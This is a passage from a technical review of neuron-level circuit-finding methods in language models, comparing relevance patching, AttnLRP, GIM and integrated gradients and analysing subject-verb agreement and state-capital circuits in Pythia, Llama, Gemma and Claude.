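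Both selections still affected the model's accuracy. Zeroing a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 26.8 percentage points more than zeroing another task's neurons when RelP chose them, and by 29.4 points more when IG-inputs did. Either the shared neurons cause most of the drop, or each method misses important neurons that the other finds. Ablating only the shared neurons would help to decide between these explanations. The exception to these drops was indirect object identification, the task in the correlation test, where zeroing the selected neurons left accuracy unchanged.

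### What frozen attention hides

A neuron can affect the output by changing where a later head attends. If the attention weights are held constant in the backward pass, the neuron's score does not include this effect.

Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a token with value 2 and 0.1 to a token with value −2, so its output is 1.6. Patching an earlier neuron swaps the weights and changes the output to −1.6, so the true effect is −3.2. Attribution patching underestimates the size of the effect, giving −1.6, because the softmax is partly saturated, but it still detects the neuron. RelP with frozen attention weights gives the neuron a score of 0. A circuit built from such scores may be incomplete because it leaves out the neurons that direct attention. Attention responds normally in the original model, so the ablation tests can reveal that something is missing, but they do not identify the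 missing neurons.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues left attention unfrozen, which keeps these effects but breaks conservation. An attention layer multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the same residual stream, so the gradient counts their product twice, as it does in a gated MLP.

The rules also have to suit the architecture, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues acknowledge as a disadvantage compared with methods that work on any model. A new kind of layer may need a new rule, and a missing rule can go unnoticed. For example, *Revisiting LRP* points out that existing versions for transformers left out positional encoding, the part of the model that represents word order, and so violated conservation. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to avoid the need to write rules for each architecture. Its algorithm passes relevance back, one operation at a time, through the graph of elementary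 operations that automatic-differentiation software records during the forward pass.

### AttnLRP and GIM

Achtibat and colleagues had already published an LRP method that keeps the path through the attention weights. They object that freezing the weights makes it impossible to attribute anything to queries and keys. Their method, AttnLRP, splits the relevance of each product of an attention weight and a value equally between the two. The weights' share then passes back through the softmax by the rule

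R_i = a_i × (R′_i − s_i × Σ_j R′_j),

where a_i is the attention score that enters the softmax, s_i is the resulting weight, and R′ is the relevance arriving at the weights.

In the two-token example, the products are 1.8 and −0.2, so the attention weights receive 0.9 and −0.1, a total of 0.8. If the attention scores are 2.2 and 0, the first score receives 2.2 × (0.9 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.4 and the second receives 0. The other 0.4 goes to a notional bias, because a softmax still produces positive weights when all its inputs are zero. Queries and keys now receive some relevance, but the total is conserved only if one counts the bias.

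To test AttnLRP, Achtibat and colleagues replaced input tokens from most to least important, then in reverse, and measured the gap between the two effects on the model's output. In Llama 2 7B, on Wikipedia text, the gap was 10.93 for AttnLRP, compared with 7.85 for a version of LRP with frozen attention and 0.18 for gradient times input. This is good evidence that AttnLRP's rules score tokens well, but the experiment did not test neurons.

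The AttnLRP paper demonstrates the method on neurons in Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft. The model completes "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", and AttnLRP identified a neuron in layer 17 that activates on text about cold. With that neuron switched off and a neuron associated with sweets strongly amplified, the model continued with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". The amplified neuron alone might have caused this change, so the result is weak evidence of how much the original prediction depended on the first neuron.

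*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, redundancy within attention. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three tokens with values 1, 1 and 0. Removing the attention score of either of the first two tokens shifts its weight to the other, so the output stays at 1. The output changes only when both scores are removed. This is the max(a, b) problem again, and the gradient misses it for the same reason single ablations do. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input, depending on the model and dataset.

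Their method, gradient interaction modifications (GIM), recomputes the softmax in the backward pass at a temperature of 2, which makes the weights more even. If the weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, the third becomes about 0.07. The first token's gradient depends on how its value differs from the values of other tokens with noticeable weight, so raising the third token's weight makes the gradient larger. GIM also freezes the normalisation factor and halves the gradient at three multiplications.

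| Operation | RelP, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | RelP, Arora and colleagues | AttnLRP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation factor | frozen | frozen | frozen | frozen |
| Activation function | output/input ratio | output/input ratio | output/input ratio | ordinary gradient |
| Softmax in attention | ordinary gradient | frozen weights | ordinary gradient, bias takes a share | gradient at temperature 2 |
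| Query × key | ordinary gradient | no gradient | halved | halved |
| Attention weight × value | ordinary gradient | values only | halved | halved |
| Gate × up-projection | halved | halved | halved | halved |

Edin and colleagues removed each of GIM's changes in turn and measured how far the model's confidence fell when they deleted the tokens the method ranked highest. With Gemma-2 2B on yes-or-no questions, the full method scored 0.59, compared with 0.09 without the halving, 0.37 without frozen normalisation, and 0.53 without the new temperature. Most of the benefit here came from the two changes GIM shares with RelP. The pattern was similar on several other datasets, although removing a change sometimes improved the result.

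RelP is meant to estimate the effect of patching one component, whereas GIM's temperature change is meant to make its score estimate the effect of disturbing several attention scores together. This should help to find redundant parts and so build more complete circuits, but Edin and colleagues tested faithfulness, not completeness. They call their solution naive because it assumes that any change to the model disturbs all the interacting scores. They also acknowledge that halving is too coarse for a single component, which may affect one factor of a product much more than the other. For example, a neuron may feed mainly into a later layer's gate, and RelP's half rule has the same weakness there.

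## Subject–verb agreement: how few neurons are enough

An English verb agrees with its subject in number, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". Three studies have used this rule to measure how few neurons a language model needs for a task, and their counts range from 18 to 50,000. The studies differed in which models they used, what they called a neuron, how they scored neurons and which parts of the model they ablated.

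### The benchmark

Marks and colleagues adapted the benchmark from sentences by Matthew Finlayson and colleagues. It has four templates, and each prompt has a counterfactual that changes only the subject's number.

| Template | Prompt | Verb | Counterfactual | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | The parent | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
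| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

The metric is the logit difference between the two forms of the verb. When a clause or phrase separates the subject from the verb, the noun nearest the verb can differ in number from the subject. In "The athlete that the managers like", the nearest noun, "managers", is plural, but the correct verb is "does" because the subject, "athlete", is singular. The model has to detect the subject's number, carry it to the last token and favour the matching verb there.

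### SAE features and their errors

Marks and colleagues expected neurons to be poor units for a circuit, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They used features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. An SAE is a small extra network that rewrites one of the model's vectors x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε.

Each v is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is that feature's activation, which is zero for most features on any given input. The vector b is constant, and ε is the error, the part the SAE fails to reproduce. Training penalises the size of the error and the total activation of the features, so the SAE learns to approximate each vector with only a few features.

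Marks and colleagues trained SAEs for the six-layer model Pythia-70M, on the output of every attention layer and MLP and on the residual stream after every block. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as its input had dimensions. In the residual stream, between 54 and 108 features were active at a time, depending on the layer.

The errors made up roughly 1% to 15% of the variance. Marks and colleagues kept them, so the sum is exact and the model with SAEs inserted behaves just like the original. They treated each error vector as a node they could score, keep or ablate. But a feature contributes one number along a known direction, while an error vector in Pythia-70M has 512 numbers, and nobody knows what they represent.

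For comparison, they built circuits from the coordinates of the same vectors (the MLP outputs, the attention outputs and the residual stream). They called these coordinates neurons, although none of them comes directly after a nonlinearity. Pythia-70M has 9,216 of them at each token position.

They scored both features and coordinates with IG-activations, the variant of integrated gradients that varies a unit's activation directly, and tested the circuits with mean ablation.

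| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE nodes that explain most of the behaviour | about 100 | about 500 |
| Coordinates that explain half of it | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |
| SAE nodes whose ablation removes it | a few | a few |
| Coordinates whose ablation removes it | hundreds | thousands |

These figures cover only the last two-thirds of each circuit. Marks and colleagues left out the first third because the early layers mostly process particular words, and the held-out sentences used different words from the scoring set. The counts therefore leave out much of how the model first recognises a plural noun.

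The feature circuits also rely on their error nodes. Faithfulness dropped sharply when Marks and colleagues removed the residual-stream error nodes, and less when they removed those for the MLPs and attention layers. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* reports that ablating the residual error nodes of an agreement circuit in Gemma-2 2B completely destroys the model's performance. The completeness result is less affected by this reliance, because ablating a few nodes removed the behaviour even with every error node left in place. The errors therefore do not seem to contain a backup mechanism.

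Coordinates did so badly partly because the scope included the residual stream, which every route from input to output passes through. Once Marks and colleagues had set most of its coordinates to their means after each block, the subject's number could reach the output only through the coordinates they had kept. A circuit therefore needs enough coordinates at every layer, and having too few at one layer can spoil it. This is the min(a, b) pattern, in which the output needs several parts at once. It would explain why ablating a few hundred coordinates destroyed the behaviour, while keeping 1,500 only half restored it.

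### Activations instead of outputs

In January 2026, Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with real neurons, the MLP activations before the down-projection. They scored the units on 300 pairs of prompts per template and tested the circuits on 40 held-out pairs. For each circuit size k, they kept the k highest-scoring units, set the others to their means, and plotted faithfulness and completeness against k. They tested one kind of unit at a time, so when the units were neurons, attention ran as normal.

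With integrated gradients as the scoring method, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP output coordinates, even though a layer has 14,336 neurons and only 4,096 output coordinates.

The comparison is unusually well controlled because both tests have the same intact model and the same fully ablated model. An MLP's output is a fixed linear function of its activations, so setting all the activations to their means also sets the output to its mean. The tests differ only in how they divide the change from the first model to the second into parts.

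Arora and colleagues attribute the result to the nonlinearity, which acts on each neuron separately. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would leave the model's outputs unchanged, apart from details of normalisation. Each coordinate would then hold a different mixture, so there is little reason for training to align a useful quantity with any one of them. Rotating the MLP activations, however, would change what the nonlinearity does, so their axes are usually called a privileged basis.

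Suppose, for example, that one neuron encodes the subject's grammatical number, and its column of the down-projection is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A later layer recovers the number by computing the dot product of the MLP output with the same vector. When the neuron's activation is 1, the result is 4 × 0.25 = 1. A circuit made of neurons needs only this neuron to reproduce that result, but a circuit made of output coordinates needs all four, because each contributes 0.25. In Llama the column has 4,096 entries, and if they were all the same size, recovering 90% of the neuron's effect would take 3,687 coordinates.

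Spreading of this kind could easily account for a factor of 100, but only if the important activity is concentrated in a few neurons. It seems to be, since Arora and colleagues found that scores for neurons varied more and had more extreme values than scores for other units. The top neurons were also spread over the depth of the model, while the top output coordinates were nearly all in the last two layers. These findings fit their account but come close to restating the result, since a small circuit is possible only when a few units have very high scores.

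They suggest that gated MLPs may have let models hold more features without losing sparsity. Both model families in their experiments have gated MLPs, so they had no ungated model for comparison. Yao and colleagues also found small groups of neurons controlling agreement in the Pythia models, which have plain MLPs, so gates are probably not required.

### Relevance patching against integrated gradients

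With integrated gradients, neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. The gap closed when Arora and colleagues scored the neurons with RelP. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four templates. Each neuron counts as a separate unit at each token position, so the prompt "The secretaries near the cars" has about 2.3 million units, and the circuit contains fewer than one in 10,000 of them.

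RelP needed one backward pass, while Arora and colleagues report ten for integrated gradients. It is unclear whether ten is the total. Moving the activations one layer at a time, as Marks and colleagues did, would take far more passes in a 32-layer model. If ten was the total, then the activations in all the layers were moved together, which distorts the scores, and RelP outperformed a weak version of integrated gradients.

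The results on this benchmark also don't include a comparison with plain attribution patching, which might have done nearly as well because its estimates for single neurons are so accurate. When Arora and colleagues scored the connections between whole attention heads and MLPs on the five tasks of the MIB benchmark, RelP and attribution patching performed equally well. For both methods, circuit faithfulness differed from 1 by an average of 0.08, compared with 0.10 for IG-inputs and 0.16 for IG-activations.

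The results held up under several changes of procedure:

- Without counterfactual prompts, Arora and colleagues compared each activation with zero instead. Neurons still gave considerably smaller circuits than the other units of the original model, and RelP still needed fewer of them than integrated gradients. The experimenter must still know the wrong verb to compute the metric, so this removes only half of the need for matched data.
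- With zero ablation in place of mean ablation, the order of the methods stayed the same.
- In Gemma-2-2B, neurons again gave circuits about 100 times smaller than MLP outputs did, and Gemma-2-9B showed the same pattern. Moving from SAEs with about 16,000 features to SAEs with about 65,000 made little difference in the smaller model.

Marks and colleagues also studied Gemma-2-2B and needed 50,000 coordinates to account for half the behaviour. That number reflects their choice of coordinates and scope more than how many neurons the model uses.

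### Are neurons as good as SAE features?

Arora and colleagues conclude that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. This conclusion is best supported for SAEs trained on MLP outputs, because the neuron and SAE circuits are then tested in the same way. Setting all the SAE's features and its error to their means sets the MLP output to its mean, as does setting all the neurons to their means.

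The test is narrow because it covers only the MLPs. Attention can still carry the subject's number from the token embedding to the verb without using any neurons, so a faithfulness near 1 does not show that 200 neurons could produce agreement by themselves. The 200 neurons in Llama are not comparable to the 1,500 coordinates in Pythia-70M, because the Pythia test also covered the residual stream.

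Arora and colleagues counted error terms in a way that favours the SAEs. Following earlier practice, they included an error vector as a single node if its score was high enough. In Llama, each error vector contains 4,096 numbers, as many as the whole MLP output at that position. A circuit of 200 SAE nodes may therefore contain far more of the original model than a circuit of 200 neurons, which has no error terms. If the curves are level under this rule, neurons would probably do better than SAEs under a stricter one.

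The choice of scoring method may favour the neurons. RelP substantially improved neuron circuits, but it helped SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly and SAEs on the residual stream not at all. Other selection methods might do more for features. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* selects features by optimising a mask over them, and reports that this works much better than keeping the top features ranked by attribution patching or integrated gradients. One of its circuits reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features. Parity between neurons and features has therefore been shown for attribution rankings, but may not hold if a better method is used to select either.

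### Small circuits that are hard to read

SAE features were meant to make circuits smaller, but also to be easier to understand. Marks and colleagues asked people from an online community of machine learning researchers to rate how interpretable individual units were, from 0 to 100. The raters saw the text on which each unit was most active and the tokens it affected most.

| | Chosen at random | Most important for agreement |
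|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 52.8 | 62.3 |
| Coordinates | 32.6 | 30.2 |

The difference mattered in practice. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They read through the 67 features in its circuit and ablated 55 that seemed irrelevant to the profession, many of them about gender. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. They gave up on doing this with coordinates because they could interpret hardly any. Even when they used the balanced set itself to choose 55 coordinates to ablate, accuracy reached only 75.5%.

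These ratings leave the question open for neurons, because the raters never saw MLP activations on their own. Arora and colleagues examined MLP activations directly in a 500-neuron circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase. The top neurons' roles matched what the task requires. At the subject and the preposition, these neurons were mostly in the middle layers and encoded the noun's grammatical number. At the last token, many were in late layers and encoded the verb's number.

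The individual neurons were less clear-cut. The highest-scoring one, in layer 30, has positive activations on the English word "it" and negative ones on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another, in layer 17, responds to plural nouns in several languages, but its automatically generated description refers to words for qualities or categories. A third has negative activations on plural subjects in English, while the description of its positive side includes the Portuguese word "podem". A reader who saw only the descriptions would miss these neurons' role in agreement.

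Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They call for better ways to group and describe neurons.

### A circuit that shrinks during training

The number of neurons a task needs can also change during training. Yao and colleagues tracked subject–verb agreement during the training of Pythia-1B and ten versions of Pythia-410M that differ only in random seed. All their prompts had a prepositional phrase between the subject and the verb, as in "The key to the cabinet". Each pair of prompts had one singular and one plural subject, and they counted the pair as correct only if the model chose the right verb for both.

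Pythia-1B learned the task very early. Its accuracy was 99.0% by step 2,000 of 143,000 and slightly lower, 94.8%, at the end of training. Its average preference for the right verb hardly changed, going from 3.21 to 3.48 in log probability.

At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons at the subject's position by their RelP score. They then looked for the smallest group of top-ranked neurons that accounted for at least half of the total effect on the model's preference, using two measures explained below.

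| Training step | 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons needed in Pythia-1B | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |

The counts are estimates, because the experimenters tested only groups whose sizes were powers of two and interpolated between them. The small rise after step 18,000 may be an artefact of interpolation, but the earlier fall is too large to be one. The set of neurons was fairly stable, since 29 of the final 31 were also in it at step 50,000.

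Eight of the ten smaller models showed the same decline, from between 345 and 766 neurons needed at step 2,000 to between 6 and 58 at the end. The other two had sudden setbacks late in training, and their counts jumped at those points. One of them needed 255 neurons at the end.

Yao and colleagues have some evidence that the count at the subject did not fall simply because the computation had moved to other positions. They pooled the top 1,024 neurons from all the relevant positions, added them to the main attention heads, and calculated how much of the improvement came from the 16 highest-ranked neurons. The top 16 supplied 12% of it by one measure and 18% by the other at step 2,000, and 52% and 65% by the end.

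The route between subject and verb also changed during training. Early on, two heads in layer 15 of Pythia-1B carried the subject's number to the last token. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had overtaken them, and many of the neurons that had acted through layer 15 now acted through this head. Accuracy did not reflect this change, so a circuit found at one checkpoint can be out of date at a later one even when the model's behaviour looks the same.

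### Eighteen neurons and one head

Yao and colleagues then built a much smaller circuit for the fully trained Pythia-1B, partly by hand. They started with the layer-13 head and neurons with high RelP scores, then added a few neurons found with distributed alignment search, a method that learns which direction in a vector carries a given distinction, here singular or plural. This gave 21 candidate neurons. They removed the least important one, tested the circuit again, and repeated this until 18 remained.

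Ten of the remaining 18 neurons act at the subject, in layers 1 to 12 (counting from 0), and eight act at the last token, in layers 14 and 15. Yao and colleagues say the procedure involved several judgement calls and does not guarantee the best or smallest circuit. The hand-picking probably mattered less than it might seem, because all 18 neurons are among the top 35 by both RelP and integrated gradients. The two rankings share 44 of their top 50 neurons, so the choice between them matters much less here than in Llama.

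They evaluated the circuit with two measures of their own. For a pair of sentences b and s whose subjects differ in number, G is the average log probability of b's verb minus that of s's verb. The intact model has G(b) = 3.48 on b and G(s) = −3.48 on s.

necessity = (G(b) − G(b, with the circuit at its mean)) / G(b)

sufficiency = (G(b) − G(b, with the circuit's values from s)) / (G(b) − G(s))

Necessity is the share of the preference that ablating the circuit removes. Sufficiency is how far the model moves towards the opposite verb when only the circuit's activations are replaced with those from the other sentence.

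| Part of the model | G after mean ablation | Necessity | G after the swap | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The head alone | 1.15 | 67% | −1.25 | 68% |
| The head and 18 neurons | 0.76 | 78% | −2.29 | 83% |
| The whole scope | 0.58 | 83% | −2.64 | 88% |

The scope is the same head plus every neuron in layers 1 to 12 at the subject and in layers 14 and 15 at the last token, about 115,000 neurons in all. The circuit does nearly as well with 18 of these neurons.

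### How the scores relate to faithfulness and completeness

Necessity is close to completeness, except that a high value is good and the fully ablated scope does not enter the formula. One can convert it with the numbers in the table. The model's preference is 3.48 intact, 0.76 without the circuit and 0.58 without the whole scope, so

completeness = (0.76 − 0.58) / (3.48 − 0.58) = 0.06.

This is nearly perfect, but the scope covers only one route through the model, and ablating the whole scope still leaves 17% of the preference. If the scope were the entire model and ablating it left no preference, the same circuit would score 0.76 / 3.48 = 0.22.

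Yao and colleagues do not claim that the circuit is the complete mechanism. One head in layer 15 still carries some of the signal, as do neurons at the preposition, which is outside the circuit's scope. They also excluded the first MLP layer, because ablating it at the subject damaged the model's predictions generally, raising the loss on the correct verb by 0.82 nats. Ablating the MLP in layer 5 had almost no such effect. They think the first layer may produce the information about grammatical number that the circuit then carries forward.

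Sufficiency differs more from faithfulness, which requires ablating everything outside the circuit. A sufficiency test leaves the rest of the model running, so it can respond to the swapped activations. Suppose neuron a activates neuron b, and only b affects the output. The circuit {a} has a sufficiency of 100% because swapping a also changes b. Its necessity is also 100%, but its faithfulness is 0 because ablating b cuts a off from the output. Yao and colleagues chose sufficiency because the complement of a single component is hard to define, but a circuit with missing parts can pass this test more easily.

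The same reasoning applies to the ten neurons at the subject. Overwriting the head already blocks their effect through it, so in the joint test they can add only the effect that reaches the output by other routes. The rise in necessity from 67% to 78% is therefore weak evidence about whether they are the right neurons for the route through the head.

Yao and colleagues tested that more directly in a separate experiment. They left the circuit alone and replaced the activations of all the other neurons in the scope with values from a random sentence. When that sentence had a subject of the opposite number, the preference for the right verb was 3.54, about the same as in the intact model (3.48). Swapping the whole scope had moved it to −2.64. Faithfulness within the scope is thus (3.54 + 2.64) / (3.48 + 2.64) = 1.01. This is only a rough figure, because the replacement values came from random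 sentences in this experiment and from matched ones in the whole-scope swap.

### What the neurons do, and where the circuit fails

There were so few neurons that Yao and colleagues could work out a role for each. The ten neurons at the subject are plural detectors. For example, one in layer 5 has an average activation of 3.3 on plural nouns and −0.1 on both singular nouns and words that are not nouns. At the last token, one neuron in layer 14 is active after plural subjects and promotes "are", "were" and "have", and another does the reverse for singular subjects.

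Five of the eight neurons at the last token lower the model's preference for the correct verb. Ablating the five together raised that preference by 24.7%. Selecting neurons only for the highest score would have excluded them, but Yao and colleagues kept them because they are part of how the model works.

A single direction in the head's 256-dimensional output at this point accounts for 71% by both measures. That is slightly more than the whole head accounts for, because the other 255 dimensions slightly oppose agreement.

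The circuit works well on sentences that were not used to find it. Its sufficiency was 82% with 13 new subject nouns and 85% with 36 new pairs of verbs. Across relative clauses, necessity was 76% or 86% and sufficiency was 80% or 89%, depending on the type of clause. On 80 sentences from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, necessity was 73% and sufficiency was 82%. Yao and colleagues wrote the counterfactuals for these sentences, such as "The origins of Imagism are", by hand. Most of the sentences have a prepositional phrase after the subject, like the original template, so they test new vocabulary more than new grammar.

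When Yao and colleagues made one small change, adding an adverb before the verb as in "The guard near the doctors often", the circuit's sufficiency fell from 83% to 42%, although the model's own preference for the right verb grew slightly stronger. They suspect that the eight neurons at the last token work only directly after a noun phrase. If so, the model must use other neurons after an adverb, and testing only on the original template could not have found them.

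## Connections between neurons: the state capitals circuit

The agreement circuits in Llama were lists of neurons without connections, so they did not show how the subject's grammatical number gets from a neuron at the noun to a neuron at the verb. Arora and colleagues also scored the connections between neurons, which they call edges, and then traced a circuit for a question that seems to need two steps of reasoning.

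### Scoring an edge

To score the edge from a source neuron s to a target neuron t, Arora and colleagues treat the target's activation as the number to be explained:

edge(s → t) = v_s × ∂v_t/∂v_s.

Here v_s and v_t are the two activations, and the derivative comes from RelP's modified backward pass. The result estimates how much of the target's activation came from the source. To find out how much this matters for the output, they divide by the target's activation and multiply by the target's own attribution score. They call the result attribution flow:

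flow(s → t) = (edge(s → t) / v_t) × score(t).

Suppose the source has an activation of 2 and the derivative is −0.6, so the edge score is −1.2. If the target's activation is −3, the source supplies −1.2 / −3 = 40% of it. If the target's own score is 1.5, the flow is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6.

The edge score is negative in this example, although the connection supports the output, because the target supports the output with a negative activation. Dividing by v_t corrects the sign, which matters in Llama because many of its important neurons have negative activations. The chain rule gives the same flow for a single path. The derivative of the metric with respect to the target is 1.5 / −3 = −0.5, so the flow is 2 × (−0.6) × (−0.5) = 0.6.

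### Direct and total effects

A source neuron can affect a target directly, through the residual stream and attention heads, or indirectly, by changing neurons in the layers between them. To measure only the direct effect, Arora and colleagues stop the gradient at every MLP in between. Without these stops, the same formula gives the total effect.

For example, suppose neuron a has an activation of 1, b = 2a and c = a + 3b, so b is 2 and c is 7. The direct effects on c are 1 from a and 6 from b, which add up to c's activation. The total effect of a on c is 7, because it includes the 6 that passes through b. Adding b's effect of 6 gives 13, which counts the route through b twice. A graph that contains b and uses total effects therefore has a strong edge from a to c that mostly repeats the edges from a to b and from b to c.

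Neither version includes a source's influence on where later heads attend, because the backward pass freezes the attention weights.

### The edge test

Arora and colleagues compared three ways of scoring edges on the subject–verb agreement benchmark: the direct version of RelP, the total version of RelP, and IG-inputs with ten steps. They took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, ranked the edges between them by the size of their flow, and kept the top k. They dropped any neuron that had lost all its incoming edges or all its outgoing ones, then ran the same ablation test as before.

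The direct version of RelP did best, reaching over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges. Arora and colleagues also report "high completeness", by which they presumably mean a low score, since lower is better.

The researchers describe 100,000 edges as 10% of the candidates, but they also put the number of candidates at up to 500,000, which would make it 20%. The upper limit of 500,000 is about right, because 1,000 neurons form 499,500 pairs and each pair can have an edge in only one direction, forward through the layers. Two neurons in the same layer have no edge, so the real number of candidates is lower and the share is higher. The 10% would be correct if the researchers had counted every pair in both directions, or if "about 100,000" is a generous rounding of 50,000. Even with 50,000 edges, the 1,000 neurons would average 50 incoming connections each, so the graph would not be sparse.

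The test is also a weak check on individual edges. Arora and colleagues define ablation as overwriting neurons rather than connections, so an edge affects the result only by helping determine which neurons are kept. A wrong edge between two neurons that are both kept doesn't change the result. Checking an edge would require changing what the target receives from the source without changing the source's other effects.

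Ranking edges looks like an inefficient way to choose neurons. About 200 neurons chosen by their own RelP scores gave nearly perfect faithfulness on the same benchmark, and 200 neurons have at most 19,900 edges between them. The comparison is rough, because the edge formula compares activations with zero, while the scores used to choose the 200 neurons were based on counterfactual prompts. Still, edges are probably most useful for suggesting how a circuit works, and other experiments have to confirm the suggested mechanism.

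### From Dallas to Austin

The state capitals task uses questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model could answer this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had used a similar prompt to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Arora and colleagues wrote 50 such questions for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the version trained for conversation, and started its reply with "Answer:" so that the next word would be the answer.

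The scoring used no counterfactual prompts. Each neuron's score was its RelP score with a baseline of zero, and the metric was the sum of the model's five highest logits. This metric is less specific than a logit difference. A neuron that raises every logit by the same amount gets a high score, even though it leaves the probabilities unchanged. A neuron that promotes "Texas" counts as much as one that promotes "Austin", since both are among the model's top five answers to the Dallas question.

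Arora and colleagues excluded 12 neurons by hand, then kept every other neuron whose score had a magnitude of at least 0.5% of the metric. The excluded neurons were each in a different layer and appeared in the circuits for every dataset at many token positions. They were always active and seemed to carry no task-specific information. Leaving them out of a diagram is therefore reasonable, but later layers may still depend on them as constant offsets. A zero baseline gives such neurons high scores, whereas mean ablation would hardly change their activations.

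On the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed the threshold. The researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital" (six neurons), "state" (six), "Dallas" (two), "Texas" (two), "say a capital" (four) and "say Austin" (three). One language model had proposed 20 descriptions for each neuron, and another had selected the one that best predicted the neuron's activations.

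The groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude. Arora and colleagues call this striking because they studied a different model and different units. But they already knew the earlier categories when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons, so their choice may explain some of the match. The neuron descriptions also left room for interpretation. For example, one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un".

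### What steering changed

Arora and colleagues tested the groups by steering, which means multiplying the activations of all the neurons in a group by a constant. They tried multipliers of −4, −2, −1, 0, 2 and 4. Multiplying by 0 is zero ablation, and a negative multiplier reverses the neurons' contributions.

Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in a way that fit the group's label. For example, when the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named state capitals, but of other states. The results shown are a selection from those obtained with the six multipliers, so each group had several chances to produce a fitting answer.

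The exception was "state", which never changed the top answer. Other neurons may carry the same information, or "capital" and "Texas" may be enough without it. The measure is also coarse, because the model is so confident in "Austin" that its probability could fall a lot without changing the top answer. Still, six neurons with high attribution scores and sensible descriptions did not control the answer.

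Arora and colleagues also steered a single neuron across all 50 questions: neuron 8,079 in layer 23, the highest-scoring member of "say a capital". It acts through negative activations, and its description is 'the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals'. They varied the multiplier from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25 and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city in the question. On most questions, steering the neuron could flip the top answer from the capital to the state. This is much better evidence than the Dallas example alone because the same neuron had the predicted effect on many questions.

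The procedure combined automatic steps with several judgements:

| Step | Automatic | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring neurons and edges | RelP | choice of the five-logit metric |
| Selecting 257 neurons | comparison with the threshold | the 0.5% threshold and the 12 exclusions |
| Describing neurons | language models | none for individual neurons |
| Choosing 23 neurons and six groups | none | all of it |
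| Steering | running the model | which multipliers to try and which results to show |

Nobody ablated the 257 neurons together, or all the neurons outside them, so these experiments measure neither completeness nor faithfulness.

### Replacing the MLPs with features

The Claude study used learned features instead of neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, which relies on a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary sparse autoencoder reconstructs a vector from itself. A transcoder instead reads the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, so its features take the place of the neurons. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

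a(i) = JumpReLU(W_enc(i) r(i)), predicted MLP output at layer i = Σ_{j ≤ i} W_dec(j → i) a(j).

Here r(i) is the residual stream input to the features of layer i, and a(i) contains their activations. JumpReLU sets any value below a learned threshold to zero. The transcoder is trained similarly to a sparse autoencoder. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token.

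For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors, and add error nodes equal to the difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes. An edge's weight is the source's activation times a number that is fixed for that prompt. Transcoder features don't need RelP's half rule, because each one reads the residual stream through a single linear map before the threshold.

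Cross-layer features also shorten the graph, because one feature can represent information that the model repeats over several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforced each other in the longer graph, which the shorter graph doesn't show. If the original model also works this way, the shorter graph misrepresents its mechanism.

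The graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin", and another from "capital" to "say a capital" to "say Austin". It also has a shortcut that bypasses the intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues grouped the features by hand, but before they measured the effects of any interventions. They then clamped each group to a negative multiple of its original activation. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model's output changed to other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" changed the output to something other than a capital.

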